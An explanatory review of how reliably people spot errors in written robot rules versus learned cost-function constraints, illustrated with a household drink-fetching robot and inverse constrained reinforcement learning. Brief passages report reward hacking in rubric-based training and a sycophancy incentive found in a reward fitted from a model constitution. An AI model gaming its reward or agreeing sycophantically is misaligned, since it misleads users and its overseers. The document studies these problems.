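# How Well People Find Errors in Written Rules and in Learned Constraints

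## What it means to inspect a constraint

In the study of autonomous machines, a constraint is a limit on what a robot or program may do while it pursues its task. People can write a prohibition, in ordinary language or in a formal notation, or they can record examples of acceptable behaviour and let a program infer the limit, which it usually stores as a numerical function. Either kind of constraint can be wrong, because a rule-writer may forget a case or a program may generalise badly from its examples. Someone then has to notice the error, preferably before the machine acts on it, and reading a written rule is very different from examining a numerical function. Inspectability is how reliably a reviewer who examines a constraint can tell whether it matches what people intended.

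### One rule in two forms

A household robot that fetches drinks might have to pass a computer desk between the kitchen and the sofa, and its owner might not want it to bring liquids near the computer. The owner could write this rule in one line: "Do not carry liquids past the computer desk." Robotics researchers use similar examples. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) begins with a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table that holds a laptop, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) begins with a user's complaint about coffee and a laptop.

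In the numerical form, the robot is at each moment in a state s (where it stands, what it holds, what is around it) and takes an action a. Its policy maps states to actions. A reward function r(s,a) scores how desirable each state and action are. For example, it might give 10 points for handing over the cup and subtract 1 for every metre travelled, so that the shortest route, which runs along the desk, scores best. A cost function c(s,a) scores what to avoid. If an engineer coded the owner's rule by hand, c would equal 1 whenever the robot holds a liquid and the action brings it within half a metre of the desk, and 0 otherwise.

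Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of combining the two functions. Leaving aside a term that encourages varied behaviour, the policy should

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ ε

where E is the average over possible trips, γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and ε is a threshold. With ε at zero the constraint is hard, and the robot may never take a drink past the desk. A larger ε makes it soft. At ε = 0.01, ignoring the discount, the robot may do so on about one trip in a hundred. The threshold is therefore as much a part of the constraint as c is, and a reviewer who examines only c has not seen the whole rule.

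In the learned version nobody writes c. The owner steers the robot through, say, forty trips. Each recording is a demonstration, and a program infers c by looking for convenient routes that the demonstrator kept passing up. The result is a learned constraint. A few of its values might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| State | Action | c(s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a full cup | Move along the desk | 0.94 |
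| Holding a full cup | Go round behind the sofa | 0.03 |
| Holding a folded towel | Move along the desk | 0.08 |
| Holding a vase of flowers in water | Move along the desk | 0.11 |

The last row is a mistake, and anyone who knows the owner's wishes can see it. The difficulty is thinking to ask for that row, because the function has 250,000 values, one for each combination of a thousand floor positions, fifty household objects and five possible moves.

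Some working systems are simpler than this. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the laptop rule for a robot arm is a single distance. The hand should stay 0.3 metres away horizontally, at any height. The human teacher starts with the hand above the laptop and moves it outward to the desired distance. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), the limit depends on what the arm is holding. Near a set of books, a restriction on rotating the hand applied when the arm held a cup of water but not when it held a dry sponge. The restriction cut the median rotation speed by about 75%.

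*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines constraints to include both what the rules prohibit and what is physically infeasible. In its example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below an acceleration of 4 m/s² because of its engine. Demonstrations look the same in both cases because the behaviour never occurs. A reviewer who finds a high penalty on the stairs cannot tell from that alone whether the owner doesn't want the robot to climb them or the robot can't climb them because it has wheels.

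### Four kinds of error

An omission is an error in which the constraint permits something it should forbid. The vase in the table is an example. The owner might write "Do not carry cups past the computer desk" and forget about vases, soup bowls and watering cans. Merker and colleagues describe how omissions get into learned reward functions, and the same mechanism applies to learned constraints. Their demonstrator concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the recorded paths pass the laptop at varying distances. A program cannot determine from those recordings whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or merely busy with the cup. Any weight on laptop distance fits the data equally well, and the robot later passes too close.

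People leave things out of written descriptions too. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, showed 35 people eight arrangements of coloured objects in a box, all built on the same twelve spatial rules. The participants made eight arrangements of their own following the same patterns, then described the patterns in prose. Three of the rules appeared in only 3% of the descriptions, although at least 74% of the participants had followed each of them closely enough for an algorithm to recover it from their arrangements.

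Prohibitions may be especially easy to leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 written criteria for scoring language models' answers. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about what to avoid carried 8.6%. The imbalance showed up in training, where the share of "contain this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance does not prove that any particular prohibition is missing.

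Over-restriction is the opposite error, in which the constraint forbids something it should permit. "Carry nothing past the computer desk" would stop the robot from delivering a towel. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in a learned constraint. Two simulated travellers, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, crossed a six-by-six grid in which water was off limits, and the algorithm received twenty of their journeys. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares only because neither traveller had gone there. The same error in the household would be to forbid a harmless corner of the living room because the owner never happened to use it during the forty trips.

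Omission and over-restriction can both result from a category of the wrong breadth. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* treats choosing between "laptop" and "all electronics" as choosing the right level of abstraction. A category that is too narrow leaves the phone on the desk unprotected, and one that is too broad makes the robot detour around a wall clock.

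Ambiguous wording is an error of the written form, and it is harder to spot because the reviewer may read the sentence as its author meant it while the robot's software applies another reading. A rule about liquids may leave unclear whether yoghurt or a sealed bottle counts, and "past" could mean along the front of the desk or anywhere in that half of the room. In the box-packing study, Cuellar and colleagues found that some participants who described objects as "clustering" around a corner always placed them touching the walls, while others only placed them nearby.

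The last kind is a mismatch between the rule shown and the rule enforced. The owner's phone displays "Do not carry liquids past the computer desk", but the robot's software checks only whether the camera has labelled the object "cup". The owner can't find this fault by rereading the sentence, because the sentence is correct. The same mismatch can occur when a program inaccurately summarises a learned function in words.

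*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from language models. The researchers took the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave, and broke it into 329 separately scored criteria. Other language models, guided by the constitution, ranked sample answers, and the researchers fitted a weight to each of the 89 criteria that mattered in their tests. The fitted reward contained an unintended incentive for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has expressed. A reader with only the constitution could not have seen this incentive, but the researchers could find and correct it because each criterion had its own visible weight.

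### Validation and compliance

To check compliance, a reviewer compares a log of the robot's trip on Tuesday with the rule, and a computer can do this if the rule is precise. Validation means judging whether the rule captures what the owner wants. A robot that carries the vase past the desk complies with "Do not carry cups past the computer desk", so only validation can reveal that the rule is at fault. Inspectability, as defined above, concerns validation.

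In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed participants a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a rule, and asked whether the rule guaranteed a win. The rule was written in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. It counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game, so a participant who found one such plan that won had learned almost nothing about the rest. In an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues reanalysed, people had the much easier task of deciding whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula.

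In the experiment, a rule was invalid if no plan could satisfy it or if some plan that satisfied it would lose. The first is extreme over-restriction, and the second is omission. A rule that excluded every losing plan and most winning ones would still count as valid, so the test does not detect milder over-restriction. That would be a serious gap for a household robot, since a rule that makes the robot take a two-minute detour for every towel is faulty.

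### How to score a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer receives 20 rules for the robot, of which 10 are faulty, and must approve or reject each one. The detection rate is the share of faulty rules that the reviewer rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound rules that the reviewer rejects. Here are five invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
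| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Flips a coin (on average) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The reviewer who approves everything judges half the rules correctly but finds no faults. If only two of the 20 rules were faulty, which is probably more realistic, the same reviewer would score 90%. Siu and colleagues found that people do lean towards approval, so accuracy can mislead in practice. Detection rate alone can also mislead, because the coin and the lenient reviewer each catch half the faults, but the coin also rejects half the sound rules. A reviewer shows some ability to tell good rules from bad only when the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate.

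Researchers borrow the tools for this from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) apply it to people who supervise AI. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to distinguish faulty from sound, from the threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before calling something faulty. If H is the detection rate, F the false alarm rate and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and the threshold is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The lenient and the suspicious reviewer both have a sensitivity of 1.28, but their thresholds are +0.64 and −0.64 respectively, so the lenient one misses more faults and the suspicious one raises more false alarms. Which of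 them the owner should prefer depends on whether a wet computer is worse than a long list of needless queries.

The way a task is presented can change the threshold without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people working alone, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity and had no effect on the threshold. Judging word themes is very different from inspecting robot constraints, but the result is a good reason to distrust any comparison of two displays that reports only the percentage correct.

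Chance level is the score that guessing would produce, and it depends on the available answers. With two options and equal numbers of sound and faulty rules, it is 50%. The capture-the-flag experiment had three options, so random guessing would score about 33%, but half the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%. Results should be compared with both figures. Luck also matters in small sets, because someone flipping a coin would get 14 or more of 20 rules right about 6% of the time, so one person's score of 70% is weak evidence of skill.

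Two more useful measures are whether the reviewer identifies the actual fault and how confident the reviewer is. A reviewer may reject a faulty rule for a bad reason, objecting to "desk" when the trouble is "cups", and the repair will then miss the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, therefore separately records "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer names the actual fault. Experimenters usually collect confidence on a five-point scale. Confidence is useful if it is lower when the reviewer is wrong, because the owner then knows which verdicts to recheck.

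### The missing comparison

The obvious experiment is to express the same faults both as sentences and as learned cost functions, then give the two versions to comparable groups of reviewers. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

The box-packing study comes closest. After writing their prose descriptions, the participants learned a formal notation and wrote their patterns in it. A computer then packed one box using each participant's own formulas and another using formulas it had inferred from that participant's arrangements. Participants tended to agree that the box packed from the inferred formulas matched their patterns, and to disagree that the other box did. This is decent evidence that demonstrations can capture what people intend better than their own formulas do, at least when they are new to the notation. The study's design favours the algorithm somewhat,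 since the twelve original rules came from the same notation that the algorithm searched. More importantly, nobody in the study reviewed a constraint for faults, and the inferred constraints were logical formulas rather than cost functions.

Other experiments also don't directly test whether people can find errors in a constraint. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compares video, image and text explanations by whether people can work out which goal an agent is pursuing, which is different from noticing that the goal is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) does measure whether people notice mistakes, in a model that predicts apartment prices. In its first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings were less likely to notice when it overpriced an apartment than people who saw a black box. In the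 third, there was practically no difference. These results give reason to doubt that a more readable form is always easier to check, but they concern price predictions rather than prohibitions.

The comparison between written rules and learned constraints has to rest mostly on indirect evidence. Some experiments ask people to check written or formal rules, but don't include a learned version. Others ask people to judge a learned function from its weights, from a map or from the behaviour it produces. Still others study rules that a machine wrote or inferred, which share features of both forms. The reviewers, tasks and faults differ between experiments, so a higher detection rate in one may only mean that its faults were easier to find. Records from systems in everyday use add realism, but they list only the errors that somebody eventually found, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without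 a count of the rest.

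## Which errors each form can reveal in principle

However long reviewers spend, they can find only errors that leave some trace in the material they review. In a learned constraint, those traces depend on the process that produced the program's numbers. Reviewers can read the wording of a written rule directly, but whatever turns that wording into behaviour is harder to check.

### How a program infers a prohibition

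An ordinary solver takes a reward function r and a cost function c and finds the policy that earns the most reward within the cost limit. Constraint inference works backwards from r and a set of demonstrations, and looks for a c under which those demonstrations were a sensible way to earn reward.

The method of Scobee and Sastry is the simplest version, and much of the later work builds on it. They model the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, picks good routes. If ξ is a route and R(ξ) its total reward, the demonstrator takes it with probability

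P(ξ) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(β·R) over all available routes. The number β describes how closely the person sticks to the task. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best route. A constraint C removes some routes, so Z shrinks to Z(C), the sum over the routes that remain. The probability of N independent demonstrations is then

P(D | C) = [exp(β·R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(β·R(ξ_N))] / Z(C)ᴺ

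as long as none of them breaks C. If any of them does, the probability is zero. Nothing on the top line depends on C, so the best constraint is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did. In other words, the program looks for attractive routes that the demonstrator kept passing up, and forbids them.

Suppose the household robot is carrying a full cup and can take three routes to the sofa. The route past the desk is worth −2, the route over the rug −3, and the long way round −4. With β = 1, the exponentials of these values are about 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018. The owner takes the long way on all forty recorded trips.

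| Forbidden | Past the desk | Over the rug | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Rug | 0.88 | – | 0.12 |
| Desk | – | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Desk and rug | – | – | 1 |

If nothing is forbidden, the model gives the long way a probability of 0.09 on each trip, which makes the owner's behaviour very surprising. Forbidding the desk triples that probability. Forbidding the rug as well makes the forty trips certain, so the program forbids both.

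### Why the program forbids the rug

The owner may well have a rule about the rug. Under the model, the evidence for one is overwhelming, because a person who cared only about the desk would cross the rug on 73% of trips. But the model could be wrong about this owner. The engineer's figure of −3 may be too generous if the robot's wheels catch on the fringe. Or the owner may have chosen the long way once and repeated it out of habit, in which case the forty trips count as one decision. Someone with no objection to the rug would make that decision 27% of the time, so it is weak evidence for a rule.

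A stricter stopping rule doesn't help here. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a threshold of 0.1 worked well in their tests. In the three-route example, the divergence starts at 2.41, falls to 1.31 when the algorithm forbids the desk, and falls to zero when it also forbids the rug. Because the second improvement (1.31) is larger than the first (1.09), any threshold that lets the algorithm forbid the desk also lets it forbid the rug.

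Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, which the researchers divided into one-foot squares. The program found the obstacle in the middle, but it also forbade three clear squares and left out some that the obstacle covered, although its other constraints made people unlikely to step there. A lower stopping threshold would have included the missing squares at the risk of adding more false ones. In a simulated grid, a very low threshold with fewer than ten demonstrations could produce an excellent fit along with a high share of false constraints, so a close fit is poor evidence that a constraint is right.

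The problem would be much worse without some limit on what the program may forbid. If it may choose any set of states and actions, the best-fitting constraint always forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. The household cost function has 250,000 values, and forty trips of thirty steps cover at most 1,200 of them, so an unrestricted program would forbid at least 99.5% of what the robot could do. Scobee and Sastry discuss a library of plausible constraints and a penalty on size, and settle on adding small constraints one by one. Shah and colleagues also add constraints one by one, from a list of the states that no expert visited. These limits reflect an engineer's judgement about what prohibitions usually look like, and nobody can tell from the owner's trips whether that judgement suits the owner.

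### Where no demonstration went

The program can also miss a constraint for the same reason. Suppose a fourth route goes through the study, where the owner keeps a cello. This route is long and worth −9. With the desk and rug already forbidden, the model predicts that a person will take it on about 0.7% of trips, so its absence from forty recordings is unsurprising. Forbidding the study would improve the fit by only 0.007, far below the 0.1 minimum, so the program leaves it open. If the owner later moves the sofa and the study becomes the shortest way, the robot will carry the cup past the cello.

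In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the true rules forbade a diagonal step up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly anyone would have taken that step anyway, and the program did not identify the prohibition. A reviewer can't tell from a low cost whether the demonstrations suggest a move is allowed or whether there was no reason to expect anyone to make it, because an ordinary cost function stores the same number in both cases.

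Storing more than one number per entry could help. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue that a single estimate of the constraint may be inaccurate, so they infer a probability distribution for how permissible each action is in each state. Two entries could then both average 0.5, with one spread evenly between 0 and 1 because there is little evidence and the other concentrated near the middle. A reviewer who saw the spread would know which entries to ask the owner about. Their premise still leans towards over-restriction, because in their robot tasks they consider it reasonable to infer that places no expert visited are unsafe.

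A careless demonstration can also cause an omission. If the owner was in a hurry once and steered a cup past the desk, a ban on the desk would give that trip a probability of zero, so the program could no longer choose that ban. It would still forbid the rug. A robot that then picked the best remaining route would go past the desk on every trip, although the owner did so only once in forty. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

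*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by inferring penalties instead of bans. With the rug still forbidden and a penalty of about 5.7 on the desk route, the model would predict one trip in forty past the desk, and the robot's best choice would again be the long way. This makes the reviewer's task harder, because the reviewer can't judge whether 5.7 is right without knowing what the owner would trade against it.

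### Several constraints fit the same trips

In all forty recordings the robot carries a cup. The program could explain them with "no cups near the desk", "no liquids near the desk" or "nothing near the desk", each combined with the ban on the rug. All three leave the same routes open to a robot with a cup, so they give the demonstrations exactly the same probability. They differ in where they let the robot carry a vase or a towel, which it never does in the recordings. This is the problem of identifiability, where different constraints fit the same data and the data cannot determine which one is true.

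Agreement with demonstrations is therefore a weak test. If an engineer inferred the constraint from thirty of the forty trips and checked it against the other ten, all three versions would pass. Another hundred cup trips would not separate them either, but one trip carrying a towel past the desk would rule out "nothing near the desk", and several trips carrying a vase the long way round would count against "no cups".

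Liu and colleagues call constraint inference ill-posed for this reason, and their survey illustrates it with three different forbidden regions that explain the same demonstrated path. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, which is a sensible way to avoid forbidding 99.5% of the house. But "no cups near the desk" covers fewer states and actions than "no liquids near the desk", so among these candidates the remedy selects the constraint that allows the vase near the desk.

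So far the program has been given the reward function. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) points out that in practice nobody can read the demonstrator's reward off the demonstrations, and that many pairs of reward and constraint make the same behaviour optimal. In the example, suppose that only the desk is forbidden but the owner values the rug route at −8. The long way then has a probability of 0.98, almost the same as if the rug were forbidden. If a reviewer sees a high cost on the rug, the program may have mistaken the owner's dislike of that route for a ban.

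The difference between a ban and a penalty matters once circumstances change. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstrator who always takes a path worth 9 instead of one worth 10 that passes through a particular spot. Either a ban on entering that spot or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this choice, since the penalty lowers the value of the second path to 8.5. An agent with the ban and an agent with the penalty would therefore behave identically in this environment, and someone watching them couldn't tell them apart. In a new environment where the alternative is worth only 8, the agent with the ban still avoids the spot, while the agent with the penalty goes through it.

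Even with the right reward and plenty of varied demonstrations, the program may learn something other than the rule the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the states in which failure has already happened from the larger set in which it has become inevitable, which engineers call the backward reachable tube. A car that has hit a tree is in the first set, while a car two metres from the tree at high speed is only in the second. Every path from the second set ends in a crash, so a driver who never crashes never enters it. The second set also contains the first, so a driver who avoids the second avoids both. Prohibiting either set therefore gives the same best policies, and safe demonstrations aren't enough to determine which prohibition the demonstrator had in mind.

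Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal solver would learn the larger set, provided the demonstrations cover all the safe states. They tested this with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations each from an agile and a clumsy version of the car. The learned regions resembled the computed tubes, which are larger for the clumsy car. If the household robot needs a metre to stop with a full cup, its learned constraint will probably reach about a metre beyond the area the owner cares about. The extra metre isn't an error for this robot, but it would over-restrict a nimbler robot given the same constraint. A reviewer would have to know which robot made the demonstrations to tell whether the extra metre is a mistake.

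### When a network replaces the list

A program can go through a list of candidate constraints in a small grid. It can't do so for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a neural network ζ that takes a state and an action and gives a number between 0 and 1, near 1 if the action is permitted. The cost is 1 − ζ. Training alternates between two steps. First, a policy learns to earn as much reward as it can while its average cost stays very low. Then the program adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction

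(average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's own routes)

where ∇ stands for the change in log ζ as θ changes. This raises ζ where the demonstrator went and lowers it where the policy went instead. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

In the household, the first policy would mostly run past the desk, and the network would lower ζ there. The next policy would favour the rug, and ζ would fall there too. Eventually the policy would take the long way, the two averages would cancel, and learning would stop. The network has no list to choose from, but it ends up forbidding the rug for the same reason as before. It also gives a value for every case that neither the owner nor any policy reached, including the vase. No training example bears directly on those values, which depend on how the network happened to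 generalise.

An experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows that such errors can go unnoticed. They trained a simulated four-legged robot under a simple rule not to go below −3 on one axis. On this robot, a rival method adapted from a standard imitation algorithm did as well as theirs. They then applied the learned constraints to two other robots, one of which was the original with two legs disabled. With the rival method's constraint, these robots broke no rules but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint. This suggests that the constraint forbade far too much, which the original robot's performance had not revealed.

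Newer methods are more accurate, but a good deal of error remains. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proves that any route better than a perfect demonstrator's must break the constraint somewhere. The proof doesn't identify the step, so the program raises the average penalty along the whole route, which can penalize harmless steps. In tests on four mazes, the score was the area both forbidden and learned as forbidden, divided by the area that was either. The average score was 0.707, against 0.425 for an earlier method. If the true and learned regions are the same size, a score of 0.707 means that about 17% of the true region is left open and an equal area is wrongly forbidden.

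The same researchers also tried a much simpler form, in which they specified that the constraint was a wall and the program estimated only its position. For one robot, the true wall was at −3. The program put it at −2.05, and an earlier method put it at −3.99. Anyone who knows the true position can see that the first estimate forbids about one unit too much and the second permits about one unit too much. In the experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a network stored nearly the same rule for a robot with 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions, and no single number in the network gives the wall's position. Learned constraints can therefore be easy to read. The difficulty comes from storing them in a form flexible enough to represent almost any rule.

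### What stands between a sentence and the robot

A sentence has no effect on a robot until a program determines, in each situation, whether the sentence applies. An engineer can write that program by hand, for example by setting c to 1 within half a metre of the desk, and a reviewer who reads code can compare it with the sentence. The engineer can instead train a program to interpret sentences.

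In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) built an interpreter of this kind for a game on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent collects a ball, a box and a key while seeing only the 7-by-7 area around it. At the start of each round, it receives a one-sentence constraint about lava, water or grass. Crowd workers wrote 984 of these constraints. Some set a budget, such as walking on lava at most five times. Others set a minimum distance or a condition on past events, such as not walking on water after walking on grass.

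The interpreter is a set of neural networks. One turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and another combines these with the agent's view to produce a mask, a 7-by-7 table with a 1 in each cell predicted to contain something forbidden. A third network predicts the budget from the sentence. To train the interpreter, the researchers had an agent move at random. The game's code contained a true cost function for each sentence, which supplied the correct mask and budget for every view, and the networks learned to reproduce them. In the second stage, the researchers trained a policy to collect rewards, with penalties based on the interpreter's mask. This stage did not use the true cost function.

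The sentence therefore affects the agent only through the mask and the budget, and either can be wrong even when the sentence is right. Suppose the household robot had such an interpreter, whose training sentences about liquids came with pictures of cups and glasses. The owner writes "Do not carry liquids past the computer desk", which clearly covers a vase of flowers in water, but the interpreter produces a blank mask when the robot picks up the vase. The robot makes the same mistake as the one with the learned constraint, and rereading the sentence would not reveal it.

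Smaller errors can also occur because part of the policy network receives the predicted budget rounded down, so a prediction of 4.9 for "up to five times" becomes 4. Some of the sentences are hard even for people to understand, such as "Do not enter the blue square. It is safe to never cross at all."

Checking the agent's own record would not necessarily reveal errors in the predicted mask. During the final tests, the agent counted its violations using that mask, so a log based on the count would show no violation when the agent crossed lava the mask had missed. The researchers could measure real violations only because they had the true cost functions, which the owner of a household robot would not have.

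Yang and colleagues tested the agent on 5,000 new maps with 197 sentences it had not seen in training, and changed the rewards so that picking up the key now subtracted three points. In the grid and a second, robotic environment, their agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations. They say the benchmark is far from solved. The scores mix two sources of error, since an agent can step on lava because the interpreter misread the sentence or because the policy ignored a correct mask. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed the first source by giving the policy the true masks and budgets. An agent without the mask then exceeded its budget by 66.67% more than the full version, so staying within budget depends heavily on the mask being right.

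Later systems use more capable interpreters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which language models interpret the rule and predict the costs, without a true cost function during training or evaluation. Experts no longer have to translate rules into mathematics, and such models probably cope better with unusual phrasing. But without a true cost function, there is no independent standard to show where the interpreter goes wrong. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) extends the idea to agents that produce text, with rules such as "Do not reveal private data". A mapping M turns each rule into a cost function. The agent trains on the cost function, so a person who has read the rule has inspected only the input to M.

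### What an ideal reviewer could find

Imagine a reviewer who knows exactly what the owner wants, never tires and reads either the sentence or all 250,000 values of the cost function.

| Error | From the sentence | From the cost function |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Visible if the wording leaves the case out | Visible as a low value |
| Over-restriction | Visible if the wording is too broad | Visible as a high value |
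| Ambiguous wording | Visible if the reviewer thinks of the other reading | Does not arise, since each case has one value |
| Mismatch between the rule shown and the rule enforced | Not visible | Not visible if the robot uses a different function or threshold |

In principle, the cost function can reveal more errors, because it can contain the exact numbers the robot acts on. But a reviewer has to read all of them to get this advantage. A written sentence covers thousands of cases with one word, and a reviewer who sees "cups" can think of vases without looking up their entry, although people often fail to notice that a rule is missing. In the cost function, the vase is one entry among many, and nothing marks it as an exception to a rule about liquids. Rewriting the function as readable rules would restore the categories, but the new rules may not match the function.

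A written rule can also state its purpose, such as keeping the computer dry, which lets the reviewer judge cases that nobody listed. A learned value of 0.9 on the rug doesn't include a purpose. It may come from the owner's rule, a habit, or the distance the robot needs to stop. Even the ideal reviewer, who can tell that the value is wrong, would have to go back to the demonstrations to find out why.

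With a trained interpreter, the reviewer has to check both the sentence and the interpreter's answers. The sentence is quick to read, but the answers depend on everything the agent can see. In the game of Yang and colleagues, each of the 49 cells in view can be empty or contain a wall, one of three rewards or one of three hazards. That allows up to 8⁴⁹ views, or about 10⁴⁴, for every sentence. Most never occur in play, but too many remain for anyone to check one by one.

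## Displaying a learned constraint through weights, maps and behaviour

No reviewer will read 250,000 costs one by one, so reviewers need a smaller display, which may leave out the error. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides displays of reward functions into feature-space displays, which show the function's features, such as closeness to the desk, and their weights, and policy-space displays, which show behaviour that the function leads to. Sanneman and Shah expected features to work better in simple settings and behaviour in complicated ones. The same division suits cost functions, since a cost is roughly a reward with its sign reversed.

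Suppose from here on that the owner doesn't mind the robot carrying a cup across the rug, and took the long way round out of habit. The program still bans a robot with a cup from both the desk and the rug, so the ban on the rug is an over-restriction.

### Weights

The most direct display is the function itself. This works best if the function is linear, meaning that the cost is a weighted sum

c(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + wₙφₙ(s,a)

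where each φ is a feature, for example 1 if the robot carries a cup near the desk and 0 otherwise. With invented numbers, the household constraint might look like this:

| Feature | Learned weight | Weight the owner would want |
|---|---|---|
| Cup near the desk | 0.94 | High |
| Cup on the rug | 0.90 | 0 |
| Vase near the desk | 0.11 | High |
| Towel near the desk | 0.08 | 0 |
| Cup in the study | 0.02 | High |

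The reviewer sees only the first two columns. The rug error is hard to miss because the engineer who chose the features gave the rug its own row with a plain name. If the list had contained "cup in the front half of the room" instead of separate entries for the desk and the rug, a weight of 0.92 on that feature would have explained the forty trips just as well. The owner knows that the desk is in the front half and might approve that weight.

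Sanneman and Shah warn that a long list may be too much to consider at once, and that people who understand every weight may still be unable to work out what the robot will do. For example, the same weights in the table above lead to different routes depending on how the engineer uses them. If the engineer sets a limit of 0.5 on the total cost of a trip, the robot takes the long way. If the engineer instead subtracts the cost from the reward, the desk route is worth −2 − 0.94 = −2.94 and the long way is worth −4, so the robot goes past the desk on every trip.

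A shorter table is easier to read. Sanneman and Shah suggest showing a subset of the features, chosen to fit a fixed budget. If the budget is two features and the display shows those with the largest weights, the owner sees the desk and the rug and can catch the rug error, but doesn't see the vase or the study. An omission is usually a weight that is too small, so a list of the largest weights tends to reveal over-restrictions and hide omissions.

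Merging features into broader concepts also shortens the table. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets the user name the concepts and trains a classifier to recognise each one in the system's internal states. When the user proposes an alternative plan, the system explains why that plan would fail or cost more. The explanation gives the lowest cost of an action in any state where certain concepts are true. In a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, attacking when there is a skull on the left costs at least 500.

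Because the display shows only the lowest cost for each combination of features, it tends to reveal omissions and hide over-restrictions. For "holding a liquid" and "near the desk", the lowest cost is 0.11 because of the vase, and a careful owner would wonder why it is so small. For "holding something" and "on the rug", the lowest cost might come from a towel, and the cup's 0.90 would not appear. The display can still miss the vase omission, because the system estimates the minimum from a sample of states. If none of them includes a vase, the display will show a lowest cost of 0.94 for carrying a liquid near the desk.

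The method includes a safeguard against missing concepts. Suppose the owner asks why the robot doesn't cross the rug but never named "rug" as a concept. If no combination of the named concepts accounts for the extra cost, the system reports that its list is incomplete.

### Maps

A cost map colours each location by its cost. Here is a rough map of the house for a robot holding a cup, with numbers in place of colours:

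| | Kitchen end | Middle | Sofa end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the desk | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Over the rug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Round behind the sofa | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Through the study | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

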